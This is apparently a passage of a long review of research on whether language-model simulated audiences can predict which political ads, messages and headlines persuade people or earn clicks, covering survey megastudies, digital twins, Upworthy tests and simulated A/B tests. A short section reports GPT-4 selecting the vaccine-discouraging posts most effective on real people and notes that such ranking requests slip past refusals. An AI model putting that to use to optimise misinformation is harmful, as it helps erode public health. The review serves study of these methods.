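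These gains are probably somewhat high for a race like those of 2020, because the ratio of 0.51 is an average that includes 2018 and effects on favorability. For vote choice in 2020, the ratio was about 0.4 in both types of race. Among ads in the same experiment, it was 0.39 for the presidency and 0.31 for the other races. A lower ratio reduces the gains because the best ad adds less and is harder to find.

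Under these cost assumptions, testing one ad on 1,000 people costs $2,500, a sixth of what it costs to make the ad. A campaign that films every ad before testing it on a simulated audience would therefore save only the smaller expense. It would save much more by testing scripts on the simulated audience and filming only the most promising, provided that the best scripts also make the best ads. Text messages and emails cost almost nothing to write, so respondents are the main expense and simulation would save a larger share of the total. Cheap simulation would also help small campaigns catch up with large ones, if it worked well enough to replace the surveys they can't afford.

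### Do the differences survive outside the survey?

All of these vote totals depend on the assumption that the average effect and the spread between ads shrink in proportion outside the survey. Hewitt and colleagues make this assumption, and they expect effects to be much smaller in ordinary life. Suppose the average effect falls from 0.85 points in the survey to 0.13 in the field, the figure Kalla and Broockman found for late campaign contact. The spread then falls from 0.34 points to about 0.05. An ad one standard deviation better than average is still 40% more persuasive, but it wins only about one more voter in 2,000.

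Hewitt and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody has tested this assumption, although campaigns rely on it whenever they test ads in surveys. A direct test would need to measure many ads separately in the field. By the arithmetic for field experiments, detecting a difference of 0.05 points between just two ads takes about 16 million people in each group. Existing field experiments usually measure only the combined effect of a campaign's ads. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), for example, randomized digital ads by precinct and estimated, fairly precisely, a small effect on the Democratic vote share.

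The assumption could fail in two ways. On a phone, an ad with a strong argument may persuade fewer people than a weaker one that stops them from scrolling past. The effects of some ads may also fade faster than those of others. In either case, the ad that does best in the survey could be the wrong one to run, and testing would add less to persuasion than the simulations suggest.

Politeness could have the opposite effect. Suppose respondents guess what the survey is about and, to be polite, raise their answers by half a point whichever ad they saw. The true average effect would then be 0.35 points instead of 0.85, but the spread would still be 0.34. Relative to their average effect, ads would differ far more than they appear to in the survey, and choosing among them would be worth more.

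Most of the indirect evidence is encouraging. Hewitt and colleagues cite *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021), a review of 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message. The relative effectiveness of the versions was "strikingly similar" whether the researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behavior. This supports asking people what they think to predict what they will do. However, O'Keefe compared outcomes within the same study, so the review doesn't show what happens when people can ignore the message.

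They also cite Coppock and Green (2015), who compared parallel laboratory and field experiments. *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field* reports a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets of results. (Later errata correct six statements in the article but not this figure.) A larger review by Gregory Mitchell, covering 217 comparisons in psychology, found a similar correlation of 0.71. However, according to *The Psychologist*, effect sizes often differed greatly between the two settings, and the results matched much more closely in some branches of psychology than in others.

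These correlations probably overstate how well simulated audiences can test ads. They come from comparing quite different experiments. Some had large effects and some had almost none, so they are easier to rank than ten ads for the same candidate.

There is good evidence that messages can differ in effectiveness in the field. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) describes an experiment in which almost 700,000 Walmart pharmacy patients received one of 22 sets of text messages about flu shots, or none. Every set raised vaccination, by 1 to 3 percentage points according to Hewitt and colleagues. The best version told patients that a vaccine was "waiting for you." But some of the range is due to chance, and some to the number of reminders, since repeated messages worked better than single ones. It is also easier to get people to take a flu shot with a reminder than to change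 their vote with an ad.

The newest evidence is less encouraging. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had UK adults talk for about seven minutes with a chatbot that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition. They measured how much people supported the petition and whether they signed it with their name and email address. Across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, the effects on support and on signing were essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.05). A second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies and found a correlation of 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

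The strategies also differed much less in their effect on behavior than on attitudes. Effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, more than a tenfold difference, while effects on signing ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. If the same holds for ads, a survey of attitudes would exaggerate how much a campaign can gain by choosing the best ad, and might not identify which ad is best.

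With only 15 and 8 conditions, though, the correlations are very imprecise. A rough calculation suggests the data are compatible with true values of about 0.5 in the first experiment and 0.8 in the second. The experiments also tested conversations rather than ads, and signing a petition is different from choosing a candidate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the chatbots changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the cause, but got signatures mostly from people who did. Winning over an undecided voter may be more like changing the attitudes of people who don't yet support a cause, in which case attitudes could still be a reasonable guide. They look like a poor guide for a campaign seeking donations or signatures from its own supporters. In the second experiment, giving people information about the issue was the best strategy for changing attitudes and the worst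 for getting signatures.

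## How well simulated respondents predict the results of experiments

Luke Hewitt, the first author of the Swayable study, also helped test whether a language model can predict such results without surveying anyone. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, published in *Nature* in July 2026, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to predict 469 treatment effects from 70 survey experiments. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. The correlation is much lower among messages that serve the same cause, which are what a campaign compares when it chooses among its own drafts.

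### Seventy survey experiments

The 70 experiments had 119,330 participants in nationally representative US samples. The original researchers preregistered every experiment, filing their plans before they collected the data. This makes it harder to leave failed experiments unreported, so the archive should include many treatments that had little effect.

Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 the material that each group in an experiment had seen, had it answer the survey questions in the role of many hypothetical Americans, and compared the groups' average simulated answers. A campaign would use essentially the same method to score 100 ads.

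*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), the working paper behind the *Nature* article, reported a correlation of 0.85 across a slightly different set of 476 effects. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali reanalyzed the data released with the *Nature* article in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) and found a correlation of 0.81 across the 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis.

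Memorized results can't explain most of GPT-4's success. Its training data included a large part of the public internet and might have included the results, so the researchers looked separately at studies that nobody had published or posted by the time the training data ended. In the working paper, the correlation for these studies was 0.90, higher than for the archive as a whole.

The same check is harder to run on newer models, whose training data may include the whole archive and articles about it. When Shao and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 about a published experiment on climate opinion, it recognized the experiment in all 20 attempts, though it did not reproduce the study's key figure when they tested for that. A clean test of a current model needs experiments whose results don't exist yet. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) takes this approach to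 survey questions and cites a benchmark by Jan Pfänder for predicting the results of a megastudy (one large experiment that tests many treatments against the same outcome) before they are revealed.

### When all the messages push the same way

The 70 experiments cover many subjects, and a forecaster can do well on such a mixed collection with fairly coarse knowledge. Suppose half of a set of messages raise support for something by about three points and half lower it by about three, with a standard deviation of one point within each half. The predictions of a simulator that got only the direction of each message's effect right would have a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects. But the same simulator would do no better than chance at choosing the most persuasive of 100 ads that all favor the same candidate.

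Even a simulator with more detailed knowledge will have a lower correlation with the true effects when the messages are more alike. Suppose its prediction for each message is the true effect plus a random error, and the correlation is 0.85 on a varied set of messages. If the true effects differed only a third as much, errors of the same size would lower the correlation to 0.47. In practice the errors may shrink too, because a mistake about the topic affects every message on that topic equally and so doesn't change how they compare. But errors remain in how the simulator judges the wording, tone and evidence that distinguish one draft from another.

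Megastudies are much closer to the campaign's problem. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues compared GPT-4's predictions with 346 effects from nine megastudies. Within megastudies, the predictions correlated on average at 0.47 with effects on survey answers and at 0.27 with effects measured in the field. The *Nature* article extends the analysis to 15 megastudies and 606 effects, and the correlations were again lower than in the main archive.

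These figures somewhat understate the simulator's accuracy, because the measured effects contain sampling error, which no forecaster can predict. Correcting for this error raises the working paper's correlations to 0.61 for survey outcomes and 0.33 for field outcomes. The size of the survey correction implies that only about 60% of the variation in the measured survey effects was real. The corrected figures are the relevant ones for a sender, who gains from a message's true effect.

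If predictions and true effects both follow a bell curve, a simulator with a correlation of 0.61 between the two picks the better of two messages 71% of the time. With a correlation of 0.33, it does so 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. These rates are useful if choosing this way costs almost nothing, but they are well below the 82% expected from a correlation of 0.85.

The correlation of 0.61 may be too high for political ads. The treatments in a megastudy often come from different teams with different theories, while one campaign's drafts share a candidate and usually a strategy. If the drafts' true effects varied half as much as those in the megastudies, and the errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall to 0.36. Many ads are also videos, and a simulator given only the script can't account for the music or the candidate's face. GPT-4 dates from 2023, though,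 and a current model may make better predictions.

The lower correlation for field outcomes is what one would expect if simulated respondents imitate people who have to pay attention. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a result that seems more encouraging, 78% accuracy for a GPT-based system on 276 field experiments, but the results were very uneven, and the sample was again a mixed collection of separate experiments.

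### Effects twice their real size

GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to a commentary by Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, on the *Nature* article. The overestimate doesn't change how ads rank, but it matters when a campaign decides whether the best ad is worth producing, or whether to advertise at all.

Shao and colleagues compared GPT-4's predictions with a baseline that predicts no effect for every treatment. The raw predictions had a mean squared error only 10% lower than the baseline's. When they shrank the predictions for each study by a factor they had estimated from the other studies, the error was 66% lower than the baseline's. So a vendor with some past experiments can easily correct most of the exaggeration in predicted effects, as long as the new messages resemble the old ones.

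The same comparison shows a problem with the common advertising claim that a simulator's result "matched" the human one. Shao and colleagues counted a match when the data showed that the two effects differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations. GPT-4 matched on 58 of the 156 comparisons, but always predicting zero would also have matched on 42 of those 58, because the human effects were so small. Predicting zero failed on the other 16. A simulator with no real response to the treatments would be expected to match where predicting zero failed only 1.6 times, so GPT-4's predictions do contain information.

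For political ads, a match within 0.2 standard deviations is almost worthless as evidence. On a yes-or-no question with support near 50%, 0.2 standard deviations is ten percentage points, and the average 2020 presidential ad in the Swayable archive moved vote choice by less than one point. With a large enough human sample, a program that predicted zero effect for every ad would match nearly all of them but wouldn't help anyone choose one.

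Simulations tend to show effects where people show none. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Cui, Li and Zhou, who had language models repeat 156 published studies. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A sender who uses a simulator to test whether an ad works at all will therefore get far too many false positives.

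Newer models may sometimes err in the opposite direction. Shao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to simulate two experiments in which people learned how many others support action on climate change. In one, with 4,003 American participants, the treatment group learned that 79% of Americans think people in the United States should try to fight global warming. Each simulated respondent had the background and earlier answers of a real participant and answered both with and without the information.

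Real participants changed their beliefs about what others think by 0.351 standard deviations on a six-item index, while simulated participants changed theirs by 0.065, less than a fifth as much. The simulation matched the human effects on intentions in three of four tests, but a forecast of zero effect would also have matched all three. Shao and colleagues chose to emphasize the belief result after seeing the data, so it needs replication.

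If the result holds up, such a simulator would underrate messages that work by correcting a false belief, as the Oregon mailing about a senator's record on abortion seems to have done. Unlike exaggerating every effect equally, this error would change how the messages rank.

### Compared with human forecasters

In the main archive, GPT-4 predicted results about as accurately as the pooled forecasts of many people, and in the megastudies it did about as well as the pooled forecasts of experts. Pooled forecasts are a tougher standard than the judgment of the few people most campaigns consult, because averaging many guesses cancels much of their error.

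An earlier test gave a similar result. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared model and expert forecasts of the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, against 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for GPT-3.5, the previous model, was only 0.07. This is a single experiment, but it suggests that using a better model can greatly improve the forecasts, at least when the weaker model is very weak.

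Matching experts is less of an achievement in politics, where practitioners did barely better than chance at predicting which advocacy messages would persuade people. GPT-4 would be nearly useless for such messages if it were only as accurate as the practitioners. But if it were as accurate as it was in the survey megastudies, it would predict much better than they do, and a campaign that now relies on consultants would gain from switching to it.

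Bickley also reports that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, which implies that their errors partly differ. A campaign with competent staff can therefore gain by averaging a simulator's scores with the staff's own forecasts, even if the simulator is no better than they are.

### Picking the most harmful posts

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested whether someone could use the same method to cause harm. They had GPT-4 predict which social media posts would most reduce people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine, then looked up the posts' measured effects in an experiment on real people. The five posts that GPT-4 picked as most harmful had lowered vaccination intentions by 2.77 percentage points.

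GPT-4 chose the posts without using their measured effects, so the 2.77-point figure is not inflated by selecting the posts that happened to score highest. But it is the full effect of the chosen posts on people who had to look at them. The gain from using GPT-4 is only the amount by which this exceeds the effect of an ordinary post from the same set.

The test still gives reason to worry about safeguards. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccine propaganda may still predict how people would react to existing examples. The request looks like ordinary survey research, and the person making it can collect the posts elsewhere. It would be hard to block such requests without also blocking public health agencies that want to know which rumors to answer first.

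### Groups and individuals

In the *Nature* study, GPT-4's predictions were broadly accurate across demographic groups, though somewhat more so for white people and Republicans. A campaign that wants to send different ads to different voters needs to predict how the groups' responses differ, and accuracy within each group doesn't show that GPT-4 can do this. If all groups respond to an ad in much the same way, one prediction of the average effect will be fairly accurate for each of them.

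Those differences are much harder to predict. Subtracting the effect on one group from the effect on another removes most of what the simulator got right, which is the part the groups have in common, and keeps the errors in both predictions. Coppock and colleagues found that real people's responses to ads differ little between groups, so there may be hardly anything left to find. (Whether tailored messages persuade better in the first place is a separate question.)

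Simulated respondents partly reproduce how opinions differ between groups. In Verasight's test, the gaps between groups of synthetic respondents correlated at 0.79 with those in a large voter poll, but were too small. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 models' answers with real answers to a Lithuanian workplace survey. Changing a profile's job role or education moved the models' answers in the right direction and by roughly the right amount. Changing its gender also moved them slightly, although the real data showed no gender difference.

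Claude Sonnet 5.5 correctly predicted at least one difference in how people respond. In the simulated climate experiments, profiles that had most underestimated public support for action changed their beliefs more when given the true figure. Real people did the same, though one might expect this of anyone who takes a correction seriously.

A sender could try to avoid relying on crude groups by simulating each voter as a "digital twin", a model given detailed information about that person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 1,784 people who had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and background. The researchers gave a language model each person's answers, ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, and compared the two on 164 outcomes.

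The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was only 0.20. The table compares the twins with simpler profiles. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error, measured as a share of the answer scale.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
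| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Vendors like to quote accuracy because it makes twins look impressive, but the accuracy column shows 75% for the twins and 73% for a model with no information about the person. The twins' average answers were also off by 0.352 standard deviations on a typical outcome, which Peng and colleagues calculate is about as much error as one would get from asking ten people.

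People are inconsistent too, and nobody could predict the random part of their answers. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured this inconsistency using a survey that asked the same people the same questions twice. They looked at how far each person's answers deviated from the average answer to each question. About 61% of the variation in these deviations was stable from one occasion to the next, but the model's predictions accounted for only 5%. Most of the variation the twins missed was therefore stable, and could in principle be predicted.

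On Peng and colleagues' data, Ahn and colleagues found that the more powerful GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro explained no more of the individual deviations than GPT-4.1 did. Further training on people's earlier answers made the spread of predictions look more like the spread of human answers, but made the predictions match particular people less well. The model did much better on people's support for policies than on other subjects, so politics may be one of the easier areas for digital twins.

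A simulator can predict individuals' answers poorly and still predict well how messages will perform. Ahn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between the average simulated and average human answers across 133 questions. A simulator can predict that one question will get more agreement than another without predicting who will agree, and a campaign that sends one ad to everyone needs only the average. But the results suggest that detailed profiles add little to a simulated audience, and that most of its predictive power comes from the model's general knowledge. A vendor's claim to have a twin of every voter is therefore a poor reason to trust its ranking of ads.

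Training on past experiments looks more promising than adding details to profiles. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, collected 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments to train a simulator. In studies the model had not seen, its predictions matched the distribution of human responses 36% better. A simulator that matches the distribution better may not rank messages better, because most of the variation in people's answers has nothing to do with which message they saw.

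### Why a bad poll can still rank ads

Part of the 8.3-point error in Verasight's synthetic Senate polls was a tilt toward Republicans that all the races shared. The synthetic polls were 5.7 points too Republican on average, while polling averages were 3.8 points too Republican. Without these tilts, the typical error would have been about 6.0 points for the synthetic polls and 5.1 for the polling averages. The synthetic polls had the winner ahead in 9 of 14 races and the polling averages in 10, so the real polls were better, but not by much.

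An ad test compares responses with and without the ad, so a simulator's errors cancel if they are the same in both conditions, even if they differ from state to state. They don't cancel if they change the simulated response to the ad. For example, a simulator that wrongly treats undecided voters as committed Republicans will probably underestimate how many of them an ad could win over.

The two tasks also depend on different knowledge. A model can estimate a state's vote fairly well from its past results and its residents' party loyalties. Those facts are almost no help in predicting whether voters will find an ad about hospital closures more convincing than one about taxes, which requires information about how people react to arguments. Such reactions may change more slowly than a candidate's standing, which could help explain why GPT-4 predicted experiments well while GPT-6 had trouble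 with an election.

Conversely, according to *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), a panel of simulated people can reproduce the overall pattern of answers while its estimates of how they respond to a treatment remain imprecise.

### Checking a simulator against real people

Hullman and colleagues argue that success on past experiments can never guarantee that a simulator is unbiased on a new one. They accept simulations for exploring ideas and choosing what to test. For firm conclusions, they recommend statistical calibration, as in the test Broska developed, which combines human and simulated respondents. A campaign can be less strict than a scientist because it only needs to choose better on average than it otherwise would, even if it is wrong about some ads.

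With current simulators, calibration also saves little human testing. When researchers use simulated individuals to make the average from a human sample more precise, the largest possible reduction in its variance is the square of the correlation between simulated and real individual answers. With the digital twins' correlation of 0.2, that is 4%. A survey of 1,000 people plus an unlimited number of twins would be about as precise as a survey of 1,042 people alone. Calibration would make human testing much cheaper only if simulators predicted individuals far better than they do now.

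A campaign could instead test some of its ads on people and see whether the simulator ranks them the same way. But with 500 respondents per ad, the chance error of about 2.2 points is much larger than the 0.34-point spread in the true effects of presidential ads. Even a perfect simulator's predictions would correlate with the test results at only about 0.15, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 100 ads.

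For a simulator whose true correlation is 0.61, the expected correlation with the human results falls to 0.09. Detecting a correlation that small reliably would take about 900 ads and 450,000 respondents, or fewer if the surveys also asked people about their views before showing them the ads. No single campaign runs that many tests, but the Swayable archive, with 617 ads and about 500,000 respondents, is close to that size.

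## How well simulated audiences predict clicks and other behavior

Few campaigns could afford enough human tests to check a simulator, but websites routinely run that many because they already have visitors and log every click. These tests also show whether people pay attention to a message when they don't have to.

### The Upworthy headline tests

Much of the research uses records from Upworthy, a US site that drew most of its readers from Facebook. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) describes 32,487 A/B tests of headlines that the site ran between January 2013 and April 2015. In each test, the site randomly showed visitors one of several headlines for the same article and counted how often it showed each one and how often people clicked.

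A fault disrupted the randomization of tests recorded from June 2013 to January 2014, so careful studies drop those tests. Editors also stopped tests after watching the results come in, which can make a headline that is ahead by chance seem more effective than the others.

The results are noisy, too. A typical headline got clicks from about 1% of the people who saw it. In the tests that Persson and colleagues analyzed, the site showed a headline about 3,200 times on average, which at that rate gives about 32 clicks. Chance alone typically shifts that number by about six in either direction, so the headline with the highest click rate would often lose if the site ran the test again.

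### Asking a model or training it on clicks

Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used these records to compare two versions of Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One version was only asked which headline people would click. The other, which served as the grounded simulator, had been trained on click records.

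Jung and An trained the model by showing it up to eight headlines for one article and adjusting it until its predictions matched the share of clicks each had received. They used tests from before October 2014 for training and evaluated the model on 2,892 pairs of headlines from later tests. The headlines in each pair had the same article, image and lead paragraph, so only the wording differed.

| Predictor | Picked the headline with more clicks |
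|---|---|
| 8B model, only asked | 53.7% |
| Simple classifier using word counts, trained on clicks | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, only asked | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier using sentence meaning, trained on clicks | 74.7% |
| 0.6B model, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| 8B model, trained on clicks | 86.5% |

The untrained 8B model did about as well as guessing, which would be right half the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model, did much better, but slightly worse than a simple classifier trained on a few thousand past results. More elaborate prompting barely helped. Opus was right on 73.7% of a subset of 600 pairs when it reasoned at length and Jung and An took the majority of five answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right on 71.2% of the full set when its prompt included the ten most similar training pairs with the winners marked.

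The archive is public, so the 8B model might have memorized which headlines Upworthy published. Jung and An gave it the first half of each of 600 headlines, and it completed only one exactly and was no better at reproducing winning headlines than losing ones. They didn't run this check on the commercial models, but memorization could only have raised those models' scores.

One pair shows what the untrained models get wrong. The two headlines introduced the same article about a superhero:

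- "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." (1.20% clicked)
- "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" (0.27% clicked)

The untrained 8B model and Opus both picked the Batman headline, while the grounded model picked the one that got over four times as many clicks. Jung and An's selection rule required both untrained models to be wrong, so this example illustrates an error but can't be used to estimate how often they make it.

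The untrained 8B model wrongly favored headlines with question marks, which Upworthy's readers tended to click less. In the test pairs, having a question mark correlated at +0.08 with being picked by the model, but at −0.17 with winning among readers. Opus favored headlines without question marks, as readers did, but less than half as strongly. The grounded model matched the readers closely.

Jung and An connect this to the gap between what people say they like and what they do. That is plausible, since a model learns largely from what people write. But they didn't ask real readers which headlines they preferred, so people might not make the same mistake as the models in a survey. Rewording the prompt to ask which headline had received more clicks also didn't remove the 8B model's preference for questions.

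### Clear winners and close calls

The 86.5% figure overstates how well the grounded model would do in practice, because a sender choosing among its own drafts also has to compare drafts with similar click rates. Jung and An used only the pair of headlines with the most clearly different click rates from each Upworthy test. They left out tests without a statistically significant difference, including about a third of the later tests.

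Jung and An also had models pick the best of all the headlines for an article, usually about four. Their grounded 8B models picked the one with the highest click rate 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

This second figure probably understates the model's skill, because the recorded winner often beat similar headlines by chance. If predictions and click rates both follow a bell curve, picking the recorded winner from four headlines 47% of the time corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5, and the correlation with the true click rates would be higher. GPT-4's predictions correlated at only 0.27 with measured field outcomes in megastudies. The tasks differ too much to compare the two figures directly, but the gap fits the idea that records of behavior help to predict behavior.

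The benefit of grounding was much less consistent outside headlines. Jung and An ran similar comparisons on logs of news reading and short videos, with Claude Sonnet as the model that they only asked:

| Behavior | Only asked | Grounded 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| News clicks, with the reader's history (chance: 21.8%) | 38.6% | 38.1% |
| Watch time, short videos | 53.5% | 55.9% |
| Likes per view, short videos, with text describing frames | 58.0% | 78.0% |

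An untrained model given the reader's past clicks predicted news clicks as well as the grounded model did. Grounding seemed to help a great deal with predicting likes, but a rule based only on video length was right 68.6% of the time in a larger sample, and the grounded model's advantage was not confirmed among videos of similar length. These logs also come from platforms that choose what each user sees, so they are weaker evidence than Upworthy's randomized tests.

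Neither model predicted watch time well. Watch time may be the most relevant of these behaviors for a campaign, because a video ad can't persuade people who stop watching after two seconds.

### Personas and simulated A/B tests

Many commercial simulators add demographic profiles to the model. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) compared a panel of ten such personas with a single prompt about a generic reader, using 188 Upworthy headline tests with clear winners. The panel did worse. This can't be because it gave fewer answers, since each method scored every headline 30 times.

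With Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the panel picked the winner 39.1% of the time and the generic reader 54.8%. With GPT-4.1, the figures were 42.0% and 61.7%. The panel's rankings matched the real ones so weakly that the two may not be related. Leaving out tests from the period of faulty randomization narrowed the gap for Gemini and widened it for GPT-4.1, but the generic reader stayed ahead with both.

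This result comes from one panel, and a better one might do better. In a less carefully controlled comparison on Reddit post titles, Maiorano found that the panel did better, 40.3% to 30.2%. Maiorano also has a commercial interest in tools that simulate responses to advertising copy, though a result against personas doesn't obviously serve that interest. That result fits the evidence from survey experiments that most of a simulator's predictive power comes from the model's general knowledge.

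Personas can still change which message does better in a simulation. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated clients' reactions to two revised versions of a business contract. Acceptance of one version was 17 percentage points higher than acceptance of the other with personas, but 15.5 points lower without them. The prompts differed in other ways too, so the personas may not explain the whole reversal. Zhu and colleagues did not compare the simulations with real clients' choices, so it is unknown which ranking was right.

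Other researchers have tried to simulate whole A/B tests. In *AgentA/B* (2025), simulated shoppers browse two versions of a working website. Persson and colleagues report that a test with 1,000 of these shoppers on Amazon.com gave a result in the same direction as human behavior, although the simulated shoppers explored the site differently from people.

Two papers by Amazon researchers compare simulations with larger sets of past tests. Benomar and Perelli (2026), in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, built personas from real users' activity and correctly predicted the direction of 75% to 80% of effects, depending on the outcome. They had only 40 tests, and these results are for the best of several configurations, so some of the accuracy may be luck.

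In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) simulated 1,000 of the real customers who took part in each of 67 marketing tests, and correctly predicted the direction of the result in 70% of the tests. They warn that this is not clear evidence that the simulator can predict anything. Always predicting that the new version would do better would have been right 57% of the time, and the margin of error around 70% extends almost that low. The simulator also tended to predict that the new version would do better, which would raise its score even if its predictions didn't distinguish good banners from bad ones.

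The real tests were also too noisy to show much more. Hut and Masoero estimate that if Amazon had run each test twice, the two results would have agreed on direction only 69% of the time. A very skilled simulator might therefore score little better than one with no skill. This limits what any company can learn from checking a simulator against its own past tests, unless those tests were very large.

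The simulated effects were also several times too large. Hut and Masoero had the simulator predict how customers had behaved before each test, compared the predictions with what those customers had done, and used the difference to correct its later predictions. In 16 tests, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 77. Most of the real effects were small, so predicting no effect would probably have removed much of the error too. As with GPT-4's exaggerated survey effects, correcting the size of the predicted effects does little to show which of several changes is best.

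The older paper *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* reports 78% accuracy for GPT-4o. For each of 1,261 conclusions from published economics experiments, the model read a description of the experiment and chose among the true conclusion, its opposite, and a claim of no relationship. Journals mostly publish experiments that found an effect, so the claim of no relationship was probably seldom right. If so, the task was close to a choice between "increases" and "decreases," and 78% is less impressive than it looks.

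The researchers also removed effect sizes from the conclusions, so GPT-4o could score well by predicting that job training tends to raise income, even if it couldn't predict which of two training programs works better.

### When a simulated effect can stand in for a real one

Persson and colleagues ask under what conditions a simulation would give the right answer about people. They borrow the idea of surrogate endpoints from medicine, where researchers measure a marker such as tumor size in place of an outcome that takes longer to observe, such as survival. Simulated click rates can serve as a surrogate for real ones even if the two differ, as long as there is a reliable way to convert one into the other.

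The conversion comes from past tests. A researcher has the model predict click rates for old headlines and compares them with the real ones. Writing Y for the real outcome, Y* for the simulated outcome and X for other known facts, such as headline length, the researcher estimates

μ(x, y*) = E[Y | X = x, Y* = y*],

which is the average real click rate among headlines with a given simulated rate and given traits. For a new test, the researcher simulates both versions, converts each simulated outcome with μ, averages the results for each version and subtracts one average from the other.

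This gives the true human effect under two conditions:

- **Surrogacy.** Once we know X and the simulated outcome, knowing which version people saw tells us nothing more about what they will do. This fails if an ad works partly through its music and the simulator has only the script.
- **Comparability.** The conversion that held in past tests still holds in the new one. This fails if readers have since grown tired of a style of headline that used to attract them.

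Together these conditions are less demanding than requiring a simulator's answers to look just like people's, but they are still hard to verify. Past tests can show that surrogacy fails, but they can't show that it will hold for a new kind of message. In one computer-generated example, Persson and colleagues learned the conversion from two old treatments and applied it to a new one that partly bypassed the simulated outcome. The conversion underestimated the new treatment's effect by about a fifth.

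Persson and colleagues also tried the method on 417 Upworthy tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. Real readers clicked on the questions less often, by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini predicted a click rate for each headline ten times, and the difference in its predictions was 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. Two flexible conversion methods raised this estimate to 0.072 and 0.079 points. Persson and colleagues describe the gap as closed because the remaining difference was within sampling error, but these estimates are still only 62% and 68% of the real effect.

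This error runs in the opposite direction from the others. GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones in survey experiments, and Amazon's simulated customers overreacted even more. So a vendor can't correct all of its forecasts by halving them. It needs human data from a similar setting, and such data are least likely to exist for a truly new message.

*LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (Kang, 2026) proves a related result about optimizing messages against a simulated audience. If the sender sees only the overall score for each message, and the panel's scores don't depend on how the sender produced it, then replacing people with personas is equivalent, for the sender, to moving the test to a different population, such as from New York to Jakarta. The proof doesn't show that the new population would prefer the same messages.

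### From clicks to persuasion

None of these studies measured whether anyone changed their mind. More clicks can still increase persuasion by bringing more people to the argument. Suppose 1% of the people who see a headline click on it, and the article moves those readers by two percentage points. The average effect across everyone who saw the headline is 0.02 points. Doubling the clicks would raise that to 0.04 points if the extra readers were as easy to persuade as the rest. But a political headline might get its extra clicks from people who already agree with it.

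A simulator can also predict one outcome well and barely predict another. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, had GPT-4o-mini rate how clearly Upworthy headlines told readers what they would get. Across 183 headline changes, the change in this rating explained only about 2% of the variation in the change in clicks, after correction for noise. The model may have rated clarity accurately, but clarity wasn't what made people click. Similarly, a simulator that predicts clicks may be poor at predicting which article persuades its readers.

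Grounding seems most useful when the records capture the behavior the sender wants. A campaign raising money can train on donations, though it would need a lot of data. When Jung and An cut their training data from 7,537 sets of headlines to a random quarter of them, the 8B model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 77.8%, only about four points above a simple classifier trained on the same share of the data.

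The records also need to come from experiments. Persson and colleagues point out that a model trained on ordinary activity logs may learn what users usually do without learning how they respond to a change. Large platforms and advertisers run thousands of randomized tests and keep the results. Most campaigns lack comparable records, though they could hire a vendor that has pooled tests from many clients. Computing power is much less of an obstacle, since even the 0.6B model beat every commercial model that Jung and An prompted without further training.

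Anyone can train a model on the Upworthy archive, but it would simulate what made that site's readers click a decade ago. Their tastes were fairly stable within the archive. One of Jung and An's models lost about four points of accuracy on headlines from 2015 when it was trained only on tests from before late June 2013, and having less training data probably explains part of that loss. What works in political ads may change faster, as the Swayable tests suggested.

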